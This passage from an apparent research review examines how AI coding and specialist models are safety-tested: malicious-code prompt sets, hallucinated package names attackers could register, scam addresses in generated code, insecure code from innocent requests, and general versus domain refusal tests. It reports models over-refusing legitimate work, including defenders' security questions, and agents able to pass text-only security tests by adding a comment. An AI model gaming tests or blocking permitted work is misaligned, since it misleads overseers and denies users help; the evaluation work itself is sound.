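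Some of the separation may also come from style. The median prompt length is over 700 characters in both Gretel's set and WildGuardMix, but between 55 and 136 in the other three sets. Bennion and colleagues recognize that prompt length could affect the comparison and expect sets from specialist fields to have a different structure. Their study is a good reason not to treat general sets as interchangeable, but it doesn't show how well any of them would suit a coding model.

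### Did the writers cause the gaps?

In the 13 malicious-code sets, the thin categories are thinnest in the sets that people wrote. We would expect the opposite if language models were bad at thinking of unusual threats. CySecBench and ASTRA, both model-generated, supply nearly all the prompts about hardware, firmware and connected devices, and most of those that ask for help with a supply-chain attack. Experts wrote all of MalwareBench's original requests by hand, and none of its six domains is about any of these subjects. CIRCLE, also handwritten, has 1,260 prompts about just three ways to exhaust a computer's resources. That focus was deliberate, but it is as narrow as the output of many collapsed generators.

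Comparing MOCHA with CySecBench is more informative, because language models wrote the prompts for both, so the type of writer is roughly constant. In both sets, the topics of the prompts follow the list of categories. MOCHA's 13 categories are all kinds of malicious software, such as worms, spyware and ransomware, and none is about hardware or connected devices. CySecBench's ten categories include both, and it has more than 2,000 prompts about them. Neither set has a category for supply chains, and neither has more than a few prompts on the subject.

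Handwritten and generated prompt sets also cover similar subjects when their category lists are similar. MalwareBench and MOCHA both classify malicious programs by what they do, and both concentrate on the well-covered categories. So the category list seems to explain the missing subjects better than whether a person or a model wrote the prompts.

Thirteen sets are too few to separate the influence of their lists from that of their size, date and purpose. A model can also cause a gap when it writes the list. o1-mini may have done this in CySecBench, which has no heading for supply chains, though the researchers could have added one.

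A list can also determine which subjects appear without ensuring much variety within them. CySecBench averages 19 prompts per term. If that average holds for hardware, the 1,184 hardware prompts come from only about 60 terms, and diversity collapse could have made them even less varied. Young and Moody didn't count how many distinct ideas the prompts contain, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

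## Which harms come from requests that look innocent?

Testers can use harm prompts to find only the harm that somebody asks for. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant for a tool that unpacks files from customers, and the assistant writes one that works but lets a specially made file overwrite other data on the server. The request was reasonable, so the assistant was right to answer it. If it answered 1,000 requests like this, its refusal rate would be 0% no matter how many of the programs were dangerous. To find this kind of harm, a tester has to send ordinary requests and examine the code the assistant writes.

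### Packages that don't exist

Coding models sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues gave ordinary programming requests to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples. They checked the recommended packages against the full lists in two public registries, npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

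Normally, trying to install an invented package just causes an error. But anyone can upload to these registries, so an attacker could publish malicious code under the invented name. The next developer to follow the same suggestion would install it, and the malicious code could spread to every product that uses the developer's program. Unlike in the Amazon Q and Nx incidents, the attacker wouldn't have to tamper with existing software. Checking that a package exists is a weak defense, because the attacker's package would pass the check.

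The attack depends on the model inventing the same name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Most names (81%) came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker using one of these names would usually reach only that model's users.

In the newest measurement, from November 2026, Churilov (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) sent the same requests to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries.

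| Model | Answers with no usable code | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The first column combines refusals with empty answers, and it doesn't predict the second column well. GPT-5.4-mini most often failed to provide code, but it also had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned. Its figure in the last column is low largely because of the questions it didn't answer.

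The rates in the second column are close to those of the best commercial models in 2024, and the one open model is no longer an outlier. The comparison is approximate because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model what its code needed, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the answers.

Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Mistaking Python's built-in modules for invented packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Churilov's rates also fell by about a fifth from the study's earlier versions, mainly because of a correction for real packages whose registry names differ from their names in code.

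Evidence of exploitation is limited. Of the 2,282 package names that Churilov's models invented, somebody had registered 25 (about 1%) within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

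A language model wrote half of the requests in both studies, using descriptions of popular packages. In Churilov's results, these requests led to invented names in about 5% of package mentions, compared with 2% to 3% for questions people had posted on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The difference may arise because requests based on package descriptions call for more specialized packages. Still, model-written prompts can expose this problem if they ask for ordinary work.

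### Scam addresses in ordinary programs

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency. The code sent his wallet's private key to a scam site, and he lost about $2,500. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this was a rare accident in *Scam2Prompt*. They collected 28,570 pages from known scam sites and had three models write programming requests related to the pages' content. Four models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then wrote the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

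The team checked the addresses with three detection services and counted an address as malicious if any service flagged it. This rule misses fewer scams than a majority vote would, but it counts every false alarm. MetaMask, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, added 62 newly discovered sites from the study to its blocklist, providing some outside confirmation. Three of the researchers also read the prompts that had led to malicious code to confirm that they were normal developer requests.

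Chen and colleagues then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce malicious addresses, and sent them to seven other models from 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests led to malicious code. The team calls this a stress test because it used only requests that had already produced malicious addresses. Even the 4.24% isn't a rate for everyday programming, since every request concerned something that a scam site claimed to offer.

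Of the 1,377 requests, 342 don't look innocent because they name a scam site or its address. Leaving them out barely changes the results, which range from about 14% to 49% for the remaining 1,035 requests.

For two of the models, the refusal rate was a poor guide to how often their code was malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 40% of the requests, while GPT-5's blocked less than 2%. Yet 22% of the programs Gemini completed and 25% of those GPT-5 completed contained malicious addresses, a difference that was not statistically significant. Blocking did reduce the total number of malicious programs, but Gemini's filter also blocked 37% of the requests that named no scam site, so some developers with legitimate tasks would have received no code.

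General safety filters didn't help much either. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of about 3,450 malicious outputs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in the finished code against a database of known scams.

Here too, language models wrote the prompts. CySecBench's filter would probably have discarded most of them as harmless.

### Working code with security flaws

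Security flaws are the most common of these harms, and researchers have tested the most recent models for them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the researchers removed the flawed code from a software project and asked six coding agents to write a replacement. The replacement could be a single function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it withstood the original attack.

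The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that both worked and withstood the attack for only 16.4% to 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89% of the tasks and was also secure in 25%. In the 64% where its code worked but was insecure, a user who checked only that the program worked would have accepted the flaw. Anthropic's safety filter rejected some of the tasks given to the best agent, Claude Fable 5, and this kind of test counts those attempts as failures.

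Wu and colleagues built every task around a known flaw and favored difficult cases, so these figures don't mean that most AI-written code is insecure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested short, self-contained functions and found that only 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked but were insecure. The same model's rate is therefore 13% or 64%, depending largely on the tasks, and neither figure is an estimate for everyday programming.

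Santos de Moura and colleagues examined 380,800 programs from 32 models in seven families. Newer models wrote more secure code in every family, but even the newest flagship models produced working, insecure programs 13% to 28% of the time. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from the security company Veracode. Code from more than 100 models failed 44% of Veracode's security tests, a rate that has hardly changed since the first measurements. Both findings may be right, because the tests differ and an average over so many models could hide progress within families.

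Innocent requests can also lead to insecure hardware. In *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to ordinary requests by writing circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Of these designs, 76.3% passed the functional tests, but only 8.2% also passed the security tests.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of code that was both working and secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four agents they retested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 46%. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved by only one point. The added sentence helped with memory-handling errors but did little for flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a program should withhold.

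*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote less secure code in insecure projects and more secure code in secure ones. A test made up of isolated requests would miss this effect, even if the requests closely matched what developers ask for.

### Why two checks of the same code can disagree

A tester who examines code instead of counting refusals can use a static analyser or a functional test. A static analyser reads the program without running it and looks for known insecure patterns. A functional test runs the program and checks that it works as intended. The tester needs both, because a working program can be insecure and a program that does nothing can pass every security check.

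Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three older methods for making models write safer code. Between 37% and 60% of the programs classed as secure didn't work, and static analysers overestimated security by 7 to 21 times. A program passed the study's own standard only if two analysers, a judge model and executable tests all agreed, so a more lenient standard would probably have given a smaller overestimate.

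Analysers also miss flaws in code that does run. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, describes a program that could let an attacker run any code. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, found nothing wrong with it, but a second analyser and a judge model both flagged it. CodeQL had stopped tracking the attacker's data where it passed through the program's error handling.

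This example isn't unusual. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% of samples and people found it in 74%. A tester who relied on CodeQL would have missed about three quarters of the flaws.

Tests described as security tests can have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues' experts reviewed the tests that came with many of their vulnerabilities and found that some only searched the program's text, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. The experts rewrote the tests to run an attack, then confirmed that the flawed code still failed when they pasted the correct fix into it as a comment.

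### Are these errors or misuse?

One view is that all of these are reliability failures. The user wants a working program and intends no harm, but the model makes a mistake. Young and Moody exclude benchmarks of accidental insecurity from their review. This makes practical sense because refusal training won't fix an insecure login page, but a better library might. In tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, 73% of working Go programs that had to verify a digital signature were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to specify a verification method, which prevents the most common mistake.

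The other view is that an error becomes a route to misuse when an outsider can predict it. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, argue that attackers can anticipate and exploit a flaw, even one that isn't very severe, if a common request reliably produces it however the user words the request. The $2,500 theft is an example of predictable misuse. Attackers had spread documentation for their fake service across several popular developer sites, and ChatGPT directed the user to it. The case has every element of a threat model, although the request came from the victim.

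The boundary is hard to apply consistently. Young and Moody's thirteen sets include Scam2Prompt, even though the users it imagines want nothing malicious.

The misuse view seems right for package names that models invent, since many of the names recur and an outsider can register some of them, although few people seem to have exploited this so far. It doesn't fit a one-off programming mistake, which nobody could plan to exploit. Many security flaws fall between these cases. For example, nearly all the models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested usually wrote code that let attackers forge entries in a program's activity log. An attacker could reasonably guess, without seeing the code, that AI-written software has this flaw.

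The two views require different measurements, even with the same prompts. Suppose two models each recommend an invented package in 5% of their answers, but one makes up a new name every time while the other always uses the same one. They are equally unreliable, but the second is much easier to exploit, because an attacker who registers that single name can reach every affected user.

A reliability test should therefore use a representative sample of everyday requests and report how often the code is wrong. A misuse test should also repeat each request many times, look for errors that several models share, and determine whether an outsider could exploit them. All five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same names, an overlap that separate error rates for each model would not have revealed.

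Testing for misuse also creates a list that could help attackers. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months. People registered the published names no more often than the unpublished ones, but the study was small and could have detected only a large increase.

Vallez and colleagues try to combine reliability and misuse in a single score, which they call Prompt Exposure. It covers several wordings of the same request:

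Prompt Exposure = max(0, log₂(average of 2^S × P × R))

S is the severity of the flaw on a standard scale from 0 to 10, P is the share of valid answers that contain it, and R is how likely a user is to choose that wording. For a flaw with a severity of 8 and fully natural wordings (R = 1), the score is 8 if the flaw appears in every valid answer, 7 if it appears in half of them, and 4 if it appears in one of every 16.

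The score gives the most weight to common requests, but its accuracy depends on the method used to find flaws. Vallez and colleagues used only CodeQL in their trial, so any flaw it missed would have lowered a model's score and made the model look safer.

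## Do specialist models that pass general tests also pass tests from their own domain?

In 2025, Cisco sent 400 prompts from HarmBench, a general test of refusals, to Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, its small open-weight chat model for security analysts. The model refused or safely answered 92% of them. That score is weak evidence of how the model would respond to someone planning a cyberattack, because most of the prompts concern other harms. Researchers have given specialist models in medicine, law and finance both general and domain tests. One medical model refused all 100 general prompts but complied with 29% of the harmful medical ones.

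### A security model and 400 general prompts

Cisco took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, trained it further on 8 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of cybersecurity text, and then taught it to follow instructions. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) state that the model had no dedicated safety training beyond this. They recommend pairing it with LlamaGuard, a separate model that filters requests and responses.

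In January 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues introduced a second version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*). They tested both versions on 400 HarmBench prompts. The table combines results from the two reports.

| Model and setup | Report | Refused or safely answered | Failures out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec Instruct | August 2025 | 92% | 32 |
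| Foundation-Sec Instruct with LlamaGuard | August 2025 | 99% | 4 |
| Foundation-Sec Instruct with its default system prompt | January 2026 | 95.00% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | January 2026 | 62.75% | 149 |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning, no system prompt | January 2026 | 54.25% | 183 |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning with a system prompt | January 2026 | 93.00% | 28 |
| Foundation-Sec Reasoning with a system prompt and LlamaGuard | January 2026 | 98.25% | 7 |

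The Instruct model's score rose from 92% in the August report to 95% in the January report, a difference of about 12 prompts. The January report doesn't explain the change. The two tests may have used different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The January test used the default one, but the August report doesn't specify which one its test used. The change could also be due to chance. All five January scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that Cisco ran each test once, whereas it ran its tests of security skill five times and reported the variation.

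The system prompt matters far more than this discrepancy. Adding one raised the Reasoning model's score by almost 39 percentage points, more than the 32-point gap between Foundation-Sec Instruct and Llama. Yang and colleagues mention no system prompt for Llama, so much of Foundation-Sec's apparent advantage could come from Cisco's instructions rather than the model's training. An attacker who downloads the model can change or delete those instructions, which makes the Reasoning model's score without a system prompt, 54.25%, more relevant. Cisco's safety results don't include a score without a system prompt for the Instruct model.

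The comparison with Llama also cannot show that training on security text made a model safer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Foundation-Sec Instruct descend from the same base model, but Meta trained the first to follow instructions and Cisco trained the second, so they differ in that training as well as in their knowledge of security.

Yang and colleagues list nine kinds of harm in the 400 test prompts, including hate speech, fraud, self-harm and malware generation. Only malware generation is plainly about cyber misuse. If the prompts were evenly divided, about 44 of them, or 11%, would concern malware, though the real share could be higher or lower. Cisco gives only an overall score, so anywhere from none to all 20 of the Instruct model's failures in January could have been among those 44, and its success rate on malware could be anywhere from about 55% to 100%. Even a 100% success rate would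 leave most of the threats relevant to a security model untested, because none of the nine kinds of harm is about finding vulnerabilities, moving through a victim's network or tampering with packages.

Cisco tested the model's skills much more closely than its handling of harmful requests. The January report uses ten cybersecurity benchmarks, including one that tests whether a model can match known vulnerabilities with the type of weakness behind them. Foundation-Sec Reasoning got 75.3% right on that benchmark, ahead of every other model in the comparison, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 53.1%. These results show that the specialist is better at cybersecurity tasks than a general model of the same size. That could make it more useful to attackers as well as defenders, but Cisco tested its handling of harmful requests only on a general set.

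General safety training may have the same weakness. Weerawardhena and colleagues estimated how much of several public training collections concerns cybersecurity. In Nemotron, cybersecurity made up 1.79% of the chat examples and only 0.68% of the safety examples, or about 170 prompts. Some of those prompts may be harmless, so safety training on Nemotron would include very few harmful requests about security. A model trained this way could learn to refuse most general harm prompts without learning much about refusing harmful requests in its own domain, though these figures don't show what other developers use for safety training.

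Some security models aren't meant to refuse. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe DeepHat, a family of models for offensive security work, as intentionally uncensored. A low refusal rate for such a model would reflect its developer's choice, so a buyer can't assume that security models share a safety standard.

### Do coding models refuse less than general models?

Training a model to write code doesn't necessarily make it more willing to write malware. Li and colleagues compared general and code-specific models on the direct requests in MalwareBench, before applying any methods for getting around refusals. The code-specific models refused 70.56% on average and the general models refused 51.19%, a difference of about 62 requests in a set of 320.

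This is evidence against a simple rule that coding models are less safe, but it isn't evidence that learning to code makes a model safer. The two groups contain different models, and one group could score higher because its members had better safety training to begin with. To learn what the specialization did, we would need to test each coding model alongside the general model it came from. The average code-specific model, with a refusal rate of 70.56%, still failed to refuse almost 30% of plain requests for malicious code.

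The form of the task also affects refusals. Young and Moody, in their first collection of labelled malicious-code prompts, cite results from RMCBench, the set that researchers built from real malicious code on GitHub. Eleven models refused an average of 28.71% of its prompts, but only 11.52% of those that supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete or translate it. These figures imply a refusal rate of about 40% for the remaining prompts, which describe the software in words. Completing and translating code are ordinary tasks for a coding model, so testing only with written descriptions would have made these models look considerably safer than they were at those tasks.

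A third comparison concerns what the user wants back. A person can ask how a kind of spyware works or ask for a working copy. In their review of malicious-code prompt sets, Young and Moody mention an unpublished study of their own in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for harmful explanations but far fewer of the matched requests for harmful code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. (Their sentence has the models "complying" with the code requests at lower rates, presumably a slip for refusing.)

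Suppose each model refused 98% of the requests for explanations. The model with the smallest gap would refuse 93.5% of the requests for code, and the one with the largest gap about 26%. Both would get the same score on a test made up only of requests for explanations.

The result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding because they compared two groups of models on the same requests, whereas Young and Moody compared two kinds of request within each model. A coding model could refuse more requests for malware than a typical general model and still refuse them much less often than requests to explain something harmful.

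The thirteen-model result is hard to evaluate because the study doesn't seem to have been released, and the review doesn't give the models' names, their individual scores or the prompts. Young and Moody built the first prompt collection partly for this study, so it offers some clues. All 388 of its requests for explanations come from AdvBench, but its 1,554 requests for code come from AdvBench and three other sets. If the study used all the code requests, the gap could partly reflect AdvBench's age and conspicuous wording, which make its prompts easy to recognize. If it used only the code requests from AdvBench, both kinds of request would have the same source, but their topics might still differ, because many of AdvBench's other prompts have nothing to do with software.

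Young and Moody argue that coding models should meet a higher standard than chatbots, because a coding model that complies can produce a program that runs as written, while an attacker who gets an explanation still has work to do. This is a good reason to report the two kinds of request separately, but a weaker reason to assume that code is always more dangerous than an explanation. A program can run and still fail against a defended system, and a skilled attacker may already know how to program but lack one piece of knowledge that an explanation would supply.

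### Separating requests for code from requests for knowledge

Testing for this gap requires prompts with reliable labels. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) used five judge models to label 6,675 prompts from eight of the sets in their review. The judges labelled a prompt "code" if it asked for software that could run and "knowledge" if it asked for information in ordinary language. Each judge received definitions of both categories and four worked examples of each, and at least three judges had to agree on a label.

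They agreed on 4,748 code prompts and 1,923 knowledge prompts, leaving four undecided. All five judges gave the same label to 76.9% of the prompts. The main measure of reliability was Fleiss' kappa, which compares the judges' agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges chosen at random gave a prompt the same label 90.4% of the time. About 71% of labels were "code". Judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 58.8% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²). Kappa is therefore (0.904 − 0.588) ÷ (1 − 0.588), or 0.767, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

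The reliability varies between sets, as does the mix of requests:

| Prompt set | Code | Knowledge | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 | 96.3% | 0.910 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 | 406 | 90.1% | 0.768 |
| CySecBench (part) | 702 | 1,118 | 83.9% | 0.664 |
| ASTRA | 1,993 | 2 | 92.5% | −0.020 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 97.5% | −0.012 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 0 | 98.9% | −0.006 |
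| RedCode (part) | 160 | 0 | 85.0% | −0.081 |
| JailbreakBench (part) | 6 | 4 | 95.6% | Too few prompts |

The negative kappa values come from the formula, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In RedCode, all five judges chose "code" for 100 prompts, and four of the five did for the other 60. Since 92.5% of the votes were for "code", the expected agreement was 86.1%, slightly above the observed 85.0%. Kappa is a poor measure when nearly every item belongs in one category, and Young and Moody recommend reporting the plain agreement rate for such sets.

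A coding model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the mix of requests. For example, a model might refuse 98% of the knowledge prompts and 40% of the code prompts, a gap well within the range for the thirteen models. It would refuse about 84% of AdvBench, because roughly three quarters of its prompts ask for knowledge, but only 40% of MalwareBench. A developer who reported the AdvBench score as a "malicious-code refusal rate" would mostly be reporting how often the model refuses to explain things, not how often it refuses to write malicious code.

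Young and Moody also compared these labels with those from their first release. The old and new panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts they shared. Where both panels reached a decision, their agreement beyond chance was 0.952. This is good evidence that the distinction doesn't depend on a particular group of judges, though not quite as good as they claim. Qwen3-Coder-Next is on both panels, although they state that the panels had no judge in common, and GLM-5.1 replaced an earlier version of the same model. The later paper also counts 98 undecided prompts in the first release, which had reported none.

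No one has checked either panel's labels against human labels, though Young and Moody plan to do so for 100 to 300 prompts. The high agreement shows that language models interpret the categories similarly, but they could all be making the same mistakes.

Using the code prompts to measure refusals also poses a more practical problem. The judges classified prompts by the kind of output requested, not by whether the request was harmful. The code category therefore includes 971 Scam2Prompt requests, about a fifth of its total, and most Scam2Prompt requests look like normal programming work. A model that answered all 971 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of just under 80%, even though most of its apparent failures would be reasonable answers to innocent users.

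Scam2Prompt also shows that the wording of a request may not predict the output. The judges labelled 406 of its prompts as requests for knowledge, although every one had led models to write programs containing malicious addresses. To learn whether a coding model produces dangerous software, a tester has to inspect the response as well as the label.

During the labelling project, a content filter on the service that ran one of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B, rejected some prompts even though the judge only had to classify them. It rejected 115 of AdvBench's 520 prompts (22%), but only 6 of the 1,820 from CySecBench, 1 of the 473 from RMCBench, and none from ASTRA, MalwareBench or RedCode. The filter may target general harms, or it may respond to AdvBench's obvious wording. Either way, a developer who tested this filter with AdvBench would have greatly overestimated how often it rejects requests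 for malicious code.

### Medicine, law and finance

The clearest comparison of general and domain tests comes from professions outside software. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The general test was the first 100 prompts from AdvBench. The medical test came from MedSafetyBench, which Han and colleagues based on the American Medical Association's principles.

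No standard prompt sets existed for law and finance, so Chhabra and colleagues made their own. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2,000 candidate prompts in each field, then filtered and labelled them by hand. They kept 201 for law (about 10%) and 142 for finance (about 7%).

| Fine-tuned model | Failed general prompts | Failed domain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% |
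| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% |

All five models failed the domain test more often than the general one. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a model with no failures on 100 prompts could plausibly have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the lowest failure rate on the domain test was 8.5%. A hospital that tested its Llama 2 model with AdvBench alone would have found no problem, although the model complied with more than a quarter of the harmful medical requests.

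The domain prompts for law, finance and medicine were largely written by a language model. So model-written prompts can reveal failures that a general set misses, provided the prompts are based on the harms of the field. The table shows that the new sets contain requests the tested models failed to refuse, but it can't show whether those sets cover all the important threats in law or finance.

Part of the gap may arise because harm is harder to recognize in the domain prompts, rather than because of their subject. AdvBench's prompts are blatant and widely known, while a request for improper financial advice may look much more like a legitimate question. A fairer comparison would use general and domain prompts that experts consider equally harmful and obvious. Scoring may also contribute to the gap. The paper describes searching for refusal phrases in its account of the general test, but elsewhere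 describes using a judge model. A judge trained on general harms may be less accurate about medicine or finance.

Domain scores can also depend on which model generated the prompts, as Han and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and Llama-2 showed. Like general scores, they are therefore not a fixed property of the model being tested.

All five models are small and were derived from general models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models may do better on both tests. The results show that a model can score perfectly on a general set and still fail often in its own field, but they aren't an estimate of how often this happens with current specialists.

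### Did the specialist become less safe, or did the general test never ask?

A gap between the two scores has two possible explanations. Specialization may have weakened the model's refusals, especially in its new domain. Or the original general model may already have failed the domain prompts, and nobody noticed because the general test didn't include them. To separate these explanations, a tester needs four failure rates: the original model's on general prompts (G₀) and domain prompts (D₀), and the specialist's on the same two sets (G₁ and D₁). The specialist's gap then has two parts:

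D₁ − G₁ = (D₀ − G₀) + [(D₁ − D₀) − (G₁ − G₀)]

The first part is the gap that existed before specialization. The second is how much more the failure rate rose on domain prompts than on general ones.

The Gemma 2 finance model failed 71.8% of the domain prompts and 21% of the general ones, a gap of 50.8 points. If the original model had failed 10% of the domain prompts and 1% of the general ones, fine-tuning would have widened the gap by 41.8 points, from 9. But if the original had failed 60% of the domain prompts and the same 1% of the general ones, fine-tuning would have narrowed the gap by 8.2 points, from 59. Chhabra and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of safety during fine-tuning, but their main results don't include the original models' scores, so those results can't show whether the gap widened or narrowed.

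Fraser and colleagues found that compliance rose after fine-tuning on harmless data, which is good evidence that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They measured G₀ and G₁ in the formula but didn't test domain prompts. Their finding can therefore explain why a specialist does worse than its parent on a general test, but not why it does worse in its own field than outside it.

Chhabra and colleagues found signs of the same weakening inside the medical version of Llama 2. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and recorded the internal activity. The difference between the average activity for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction", which indicates how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. Fine-tuning weakened the signal along this direction by about a quarter at the layer they examined. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench,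 but the fine-tuned model refused all 100 AdvBench prompts in the ordinary test. So a general test can miss a loss of safety even on its own subjects if its prompts are so blatant that a weakened model still refuses them.

The team then tried to repair the models without further training. Their method, SPECTRA, adjusts a fine-tuned model's weights using the refusal direction from the original model. It selects which part of the weights to adjust using general harmful prompts, without safety examples from the specialist field. Failures on the domain tests fell from 28.8% to 11.6% for the Llama 2 medical model, from 17.0% to 6.5% for the law model, and from 71.8% to 7.0% for the Gemma 2 finance model. The Llama 2 finance model barely changed, going from twelve failures out of 142 to ten.

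These improvements suggest that the models could already recognize many of the domain requests as harmful but weren't inclined strongly enough to refuse them. If they had lacked that knowledge, a repair based on general prompts probably wouldn't have helped so much. But the result doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the failures, because the repair may have made the specialists more cautious than their parent models were. The team also tuned the strength of the adjustment for each model, so the improvement might be smaller on a new model.

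A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests. Chhabra and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless instructions, and the share refused changed by −0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. The instructions came from a general collection, so this test has the same weakness as a general harm test. It can't show whether the medical model would now refuse, for example, a doctor's question about a dangerous dose.

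The evidence for security and coding models is even less complete. Cisco's reports include Foundation-Sec's results on a general set but no separate test of harmful security requests. The coding-model study appears to have compared two kinds of request within each specialist model, but the published summary doesn't include the general models the specialists came from. Li and colleagues tested both general and code-specific models on malicious requests, but as separate groups rather than matched pairs.

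A developer with access to both models can get all four figures by running the general and domain sets on the specialist and its parent, with the same system prompt and judge. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would also help, given how much Fraser and colleagues' scores varied between copies of the same model. If the parent refused the domain prompts and the specialist doesn't, restoring the parent's refusals may be enough. If the parent also failed them, the developer would instead need safety training that covers the specialist's field.

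## What can a harm prompt measure when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing?

A developer who tests a security model on security prompts has to decide which ones the model should refuse, and the text of a prompt is often not enough to tell. If a user asks for a program that exploits a flaw in a mail server, a good security model should write it for a tester hired by the server's owner but not for a thief, and the contract that distinguishes them isn't in the prompt. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of work "inherently dual use" because the same skills serve attack and defense.

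If an attacker and a defender send the same words, and the model has no other information about them, it has to treat them alike, so its refusal rate for attackers equals its over-refusal rate for defenders. Oathout and colleagues write that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders, though they give no figures. If 990 of every 1,000 users were defenders and the other ten were attackers, a model that declined 90% of these requests would turn away 891 defenders to stop nine attackers. That might still be worthwhile if the nine could do enormous damage and couldn't get the same help elsewhere.

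A harm prompt that names a victim or declares a criminal purpose avoids the problem, because a model should refuse it no matter who sends it. But it measures only whether the model recognizes declared intent, which real attackers have good reason to leave out.

### How often do models refuse defenders?

The most direct evidence comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a contest in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 single-message conversations from the contest, using three models released in 2024. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was an over-refusal.

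The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The team's pattern-matching program also counted responses as refusals if they sent the student to a professional or gave only generic advice. That makes sense for measuring whether defenders got help, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those from other tests. The models are also too old for these rates to be a good guide to current models.

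The models most often refused requests for help with some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer's setup) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading activity logs.

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted requests that students had already written instead of writing each request both ways. Students probably used those words more often for riskier tasks, so the task may explain part of the gap. The published rates also imply that only about 120 requests contained the words, so roughly 255 of the 291 refusals were of requests without them.

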